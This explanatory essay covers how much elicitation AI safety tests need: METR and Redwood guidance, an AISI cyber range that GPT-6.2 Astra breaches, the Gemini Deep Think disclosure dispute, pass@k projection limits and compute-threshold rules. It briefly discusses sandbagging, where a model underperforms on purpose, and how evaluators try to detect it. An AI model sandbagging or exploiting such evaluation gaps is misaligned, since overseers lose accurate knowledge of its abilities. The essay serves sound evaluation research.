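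Readers seldom get a warning about this. In the audit, 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested. A study of a small, cheap model without tools can then lead to a headline about what AI cannot do. Nobody reran the experiments, so the audit doesn't show that any particular paper would reach a different conclusion with a better model.

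### What a published score should disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items and would have journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model or the reasoning mode. Their items mostly describe how the model was set up. Agent tests also need the limits and the scoring rules. A short version for any published score would include:

- the exact model version, the provider and the date of the test
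- the benchmark version and which tasks the testers used
- the prompt, sampling settings and reasoning effort, for every model in the comparison
- the scaffold and tools, and how much tuning each model received and on which tasks
- the limits on tokens, time, turns and money, whether input tokens count, and whether the agent knew the limits
- the number of attempts, how they became one score, and the margin of error
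- any feedback during the run, and which submission counted
- how the testers scored crashes, refusals, unfinished runs and cheating
- the tokens and money actually spent, and the share of runs that hit a limit

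## How much elicitation a safety test needs

Underestimating a model when choosing an office assistant may lead a company to buy the wrong product, but the same mistake in a safety test may lead a developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Let π be the share of new models that have some dangerous ability, and e the chance that a test finds the ability when it is there. If the test never raises a false alarm, the share of passing models that are dangerous anyway is

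r = π(1 − e) / (1 − πe)

Suppose a fifth of new models have a dangerous ability and the test finds it half the time. Of 100 models, 90 pass, and 10 of those (11%) have the ability. If better elicitation raises the detection rate to 90%, 82 pass, and 2 of those (2.4%) have it.

Elicitation matters mostly for negative results. Once a model has carried out a dangerous task, testers know it can, however little effort they put into elicitation. A failure is evidence that the model lacks the ability only if they tried hard enough to elicit it.

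### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines were an early attempt to define how hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities. Under the guidelines, testers aim for the score a model would reach after plausible later improvements, not its score at the time of testing. METR gave three reasons: someone might steal the model or retrain a published copy, users might find better prompts than the testers did, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

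Testers start with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, giving it the best available scaffold, and picking the strongest version if there are several. They then read the failed runs on practice tasks and separate easily fixed failures from real limits. They keep fixing and rerunning until no easily fixed failures remain and they have dealt with every other major kind of failure. They may also stop once they have fixed the five most important kinds and new kinds keep appearing. They run the final test only after they finish this work.

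METR also listed warning signs. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the score drops when testers exclude or repeat faulty runs, they may be gaming the result. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and another team can check this by trying to improve it.

A companion protocol set the minimum compute budget for each task at twice what it would cost to have a person do it. If the person costs $120 an hour, an eight-hour task would get at least $1,920 per attempt. Tests since then have often spent much less. For example, AISI's hacking runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

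The protocol also put the burden of proof on the developer. If a safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes that threshold, the developer must either run more tests or treat the model as above the threshold.

The margin for later improvement had to allow for further training as well as better prompts. METR judged that a model with a time horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after training with up to four times as much effective compute. METR calculated that horizon with a simpler formula than it uses now, but today's leading models are so far past one hour that the judgment no longer applies to them.

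### Who might misuse the model

Twice the human cost is a rule of thumb. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives a principle for deciding how much effort to put into elicitation. Testers stand in for the people who might misuse a model, so they must be at least as capable as those people.

Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are more skilled. They can't match the community that improves open models, but a lone terrorist can use only what that community publishes, and the contractors can use it too.

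This only covers the scaffolds and training methods available at the time of the test. These improve, so the developer has to repeat the tests from time to time. Repeating them is enough if the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can still react to a worse result. If the developer plans to release the weights, it has to forecast these improvements beforehand.

The comparison is much less reassuring when the potential misuser is a government, because a state's hacking agency may have more staff, money and time than any testing team.

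Potential misusers also differ in whether they can train the model further. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning can remove refusals and teach the model to use tools well. In *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered a hidden programming skill that prompts could not. Testing with prompts alone may therefore be adequate for a hosted model that users cannot retrain, but not for one whose weights someone might publish or steal.

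Fine-tuning can make a test overstate or understate a model's ability. If the training tasks are too similar to the test, the model may learn a skill it didn't have. That result still matters if someone misusing the model could do the same training, but it overstates what the released model can do. Training on human demonstrations can hold a model back when its best strategy isn't a human one. Redwood Research points out, for example, that agents on METR's research benchmark RE-Bench checked their score about eight times as often as people did.

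A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning can counter this if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the graders can recognise good work. Neither condition is certain, especially where the model knows more than its graders. If a model falls suddenly below the trend of earlier models, or fails tasks easier than others it solves, that would suggest sandbagging but not prove it.

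### An attack for $168

In December 2026, a test of OpenAI's newest models showed that a positive result can cost little money. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, which used AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network on which models practise attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for the models to find, and its defences were much stronger.

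Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, but they don't prove that it always succeeds.

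The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several conditions favoured the models, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
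- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack.
- One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The absence of defenders may matter most, since they would have had 15 hours to notice something in a typical run. The router fault removed a stage of the attack, so the result doesn't show that the models could have completed the whole route AISI intended. But the favourable conditions can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol still failed under them.

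Zorz reports that AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human helper could also improve the results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra only from 10 to 13 November, before its release, which left little time for repeated rounds of elicitation. The success rate was already 100%, so more elicitation could have made the attack cheaper or faster but could hardly have changed the verdict. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

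The models succeeded on a budget of $168, which almost anyone could afford, so evaluators don't need to argue about how much a state might spend. They would have had to if the models had failed.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think's missing model card

Shortly before it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses much more test-time compute. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Google published no safety results with the upgrade, although an earlier version had its own model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

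In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi describes a dispute between Google and critics who objected that a company could escape scrutiny by publishing nothing. After correcting an initial statement, Google said its safety framework did not strictly require a new evaluation, but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them soon.

OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the critics were missing the point, because anyone could already get abilities far beyond Deep Think's by building a scaffold that used even more compute. Most safety frameworks dated from about 2023, before test-time compute mattered so much. Brown thought Google should have measured what Gemini 3 Pro could do with, say, $1,000 of compute and a very good scaffold. If such tests were normal, releasing Deep Think would hardly change the risk.

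thezvi had two objections. If Google's scaffold was much better than what outsiders could build, it needed its own tests. And even if outsiders could have built it, working out how to spend $1,000 well is a large part of the difficulty. A product that does it at the press of a button gives an unskilled misuser something new.

It later turned out that the upgrade ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google reported that this model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro must have scored below 39%, so the new model accounts for at least 38 points of the improvement and Deep Think for 7.5 more. Spending more on Gemini 3 Pro might never have closed that gap, so Brown's defence of the release was much weaker than it seemed. The general point about measuring models at high budgets doesn't depend on this case.

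Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports safety evaluations done mostly in Deep Think mode. In hacking, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google took the cost of compute into account. Even at high levels of compute, it showed no sign of greater ability. The second finding is more relevant to a wealthy attacker, who doesn't need value for money. But the card doesn't report the scores or how much compute was used, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

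In June 2026 Brown went further, arguing that a state could spend over $10 million on a single task it cared about, while a reliable test needs thousands of runs. At $10 million each, even 1,000 runs would cost $10 billion. Testers therefore have to run models on smaller budgets and project the results to larger ones. Brown wants safety frameworks to account for realistic high spending in this way.

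### Can testers project to larger budgets?

The simplest projection extends a straight line beyond the tested budgets, assuming that each doubling of the budget adds the same gain. A $10 million run has a million times the budget of a $10 run, which is about 20 doublings.

AISI illustrates equal gains with a success rate that starts at 30% with 50 million tokens and rises 5.4 points with each doubling of the budget. At that rate, success would reach 100% after 13 doublings. If the first budget costs $10, every task in the collection would then be solvable for about $80,000. That could be true only if the unsolved tasks are spread over larger budgets in the same way as the solved ones. Some may need a skill the model doesn't have, in which case the gains would shrink much earlier, at a budget that can't be determined from the tested range.

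A few late successes can greatly change the projection. Suppose 50 runs are capped at 10 million tokens, and 20 succeed before 5 million and none afterwards. The last doubling of the budget added nothing, so a tester who extends that slope will predict a 40% success rate at any larger budget. If one more run succeeds at 9 million tokens, the last doubling added 2 percentage points, and the tester will predict 82% after another 20 doublings. Fitting the line to the whole curve makes it less sensitive to a single run, but the prediction then rests on easier tasks, which are weak evidence about the hardest ones.

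Long tasks may leave testers with no successes to project from. If token use is proportional to cost, the $50 run on Zero Energy took about 22 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, AISI would probably have recorded no successes by GPT-6.2 Astra, and a projection from those results would have stayed at zero. Scoring partial progress helps. On The Last Ones, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps without finishing, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. This progress gave some warning that a complete attack was getting close. Step counts are still hard to extrapolate, because one difficult step can block all the later ones.

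GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used about $11 of compute an hour. At that rate, a single agent would need about a century to spend $10 million. A state that wanted results quickly would have to run thousands of agents in parallel, so the tester has to predict how success grows with the number of attempts as well as with their length.

Recent work on pass@k shows how hard it is to decide how much elicitation a safety test needs. If a model solves a task once in a thousand tries on average, 16 attempts will all fail 98% of the time, but 1,000 attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time.

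Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. With p as a task's success rate, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is

R(k) = average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all tasks.

If testers make n attempts per task and look only at how many tasks had each number of successes, they can determine R(k) up to k = n. For larger k, different sets of success rates generally fit the same results but predict different values of R(k). In one example, two sets produce identical results for 64 attempts per task, but the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially in one and only as 1/(k + 1) in the other. Testers can distinguish the two only by making more attempts per task, not by adding tasks.

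Singh and Singh measured the uncertainty using the published Llama 3 data from *Large Language Monkeys*, which has 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated what a tester with 16 attempts could have concluded about the failure rate at 1,000 attempts. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible rate was between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lowest. On MATH, the factor was 183 for the smaller model and 2,612 for the larger.

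Those factors exaggerate the practical problem when failure is rare. A failure rate between 0.001% and 2.6% also spans a factor of 2,600, but an attacker would succeed at least 97% of the time anywhere in that range. More attempts also greatly reduced the uncertainty, to about 3% on MATH with 64 attempts per problem. But the calculation assumed enough tasks to eliminate ordinary sampling error, so a real test would have more uncertainty.

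To get a single number, a tester must assume how success rates vary between tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several ways to do this, again using 10,000 attempts as the truth. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms did particularly poorly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method based on a distribution of success rates did better, but it consistently underestimated success at large k, which in a safety test would make a model look safer than it is.

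The paper's own method gives hard problems more attempts and fits a beta-binomial model, which describes the spread of success rates with a flexible curve. When Singh and Singh applied that model to data with the same number of attempts on every problem, it moderately overstated the remaining failures in three of their four cases. In the fourth, it understated them by a factor of at least 85.

These studies tested older models on mathematics and programming problems, where attempts are independent and each can be checked against a known answer. Agents attacking a network could share what they learn, so the projections could be too low even if the statistics were perfect. Projecting over one or two doublings of the budget can still be useful, because an error in the slope matters little over that range. For a budget a million times larger, or about 20 doublings, the result depends mostly on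 assumptions. Testers can check those assumptions by setting aside their largest-budget runs and trying to predict them from the smaller ones. A few much more expensive runs would be a better check. Ten runs at $10,000 each would cost $100,000, which a leading developer can afford, and would cover half of the 20 doublings.

### What frameworks ask developers to do

Google builds a margin into the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists weapons information, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation as the main areas of risk, and describes an exploratory approach to misalignment. In each area, Google sets a critical capability level and a lower alert threshold. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

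This "safety buffer" resembles METR's margin for later improvement, but it has to cover both progress in the next models and any ability the testers failed to elicit in the current one. If a test misses half of what a model can do, the missed ability uses up part of the buffer. Google tests at regular intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. The Deep Think dispute was partly about whether a new way of running a model counts as such a jump.

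Like Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for hacking, so Google DeepMind tested it further, with and without Deep Think, and concluded that it was still below the critical level. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research, the model averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. This was still below the alert threshold for AI research. On one task, the model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

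OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties action to thresholds. When its models approached the "High" threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. It has since promised the same approach for hacking, along with recommended security controls for outside partners that run the riskier evaluations. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking at launch, and Constantin reports that AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with that rating.

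In the European Union, the AI Act comes with a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes three reforms that could become technical annexes to it:

- Developers would declare the highest reasoning budget that users can set for a single call to the model.
- They would test for dangerous abilities at that budget, not at a lower default.
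- For high-risk uses, they would keep full records of the model's reasoning, which auditors could request.

Requiring tests at the highest available budget would settle a case like Deep Think, because the new mode would need a test no matter who built the scaffold. But a per-call limit is a poor measure for an agent. As Caparelli Piochi notes, one task can involve hundreds of calls, and an agent with tools may be dangerous even if each call looks harmless. The declared budget would therefore need to cover the whole run. Users of open models choose their own limits, so developers of those models could only describe the risks in the model card.

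### Laws based on training compute

Legislators have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, because it is easy to measure before a model is finished. Compute is counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act's strictest tier for general-purpose models starts at 10²⁵ FLOPs, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

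Test-time compute weakens the link between these numbers and what a model can do. In the Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord worries that users could raise a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs to the level of one trained with 10²⁷ by using more compute when they run it.

Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1 as a real example. Its training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This shows that a model under the threshold can reach the frontier of its time, but it is weaker evidence about test-time compute, because o1 also reasoned at length. Efficient training may explain much of the match.

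*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much extra inference compute can make up for less training compute. To reach 70% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, the best models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOPs needed about 111,000 tokens, and those trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The paper estimates that a tenfold reduction in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), although the token counts differ only 14-fold. Both figures fall within the 10- to 100-fold range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated.

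If the same rate held over the thousandfold gap that worries Ord, users would have to multiply their spending by 3,000 to 16,000. A task that normally costs $10 would then cost $30,000 to $160,000, which a state could easily afford. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that the rate holds over so large a gap, because scores in every period levelled off after some number of tokens. However, the data come from different models on mostly short benchmarks, and the models that used the most tokens were not always the best. The steady gains in AISI's hacking tests suggest that scores on long tasks could level off much later.

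How well extra inference substitutes for training also varies with the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on the scientific programming test SciCode, but the smaller one gained more on τ²-bench. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks, so for the tasks that worry regulators most, extra inference may be a poor substitute for training. This comparison covers only two models at three effort settings each.

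Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful but should allow for what inference can add. The estimates suggest that if a regulator wants to catch every model that can match an ordinary 10²⁵ model, and expects some users to spend 14 to 25 times the usual number of tokens, the threshold has to be about 10²⁴. That threshold would also cover many models that nobody runs with that many tokens. A regulator could instead keep the threshold as a first filter and require tests at high token budgets for any model that does well on a cheap screening test, whatever its training compute.

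Ruiloba Portilla also estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though the rate varies enormously between score levels. At that rate, work that costs $10 million this year would cost about $137,000 next year, usually by using a newer model. A developer that rules out an attack because only a state could afford it may therefore have to repeat the assessment within months.

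Ord also worries that developers could use heavy inference to produce high-quality training data, then train a better model of about the same size on it. The new model would then have the added ability without needing the heavy inference. Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial evidence that this is happening, mainly that inference is getting cheaper and that developers train smaller models on more data. A threshold based only on the final training run would leave out the compute used to make the data.
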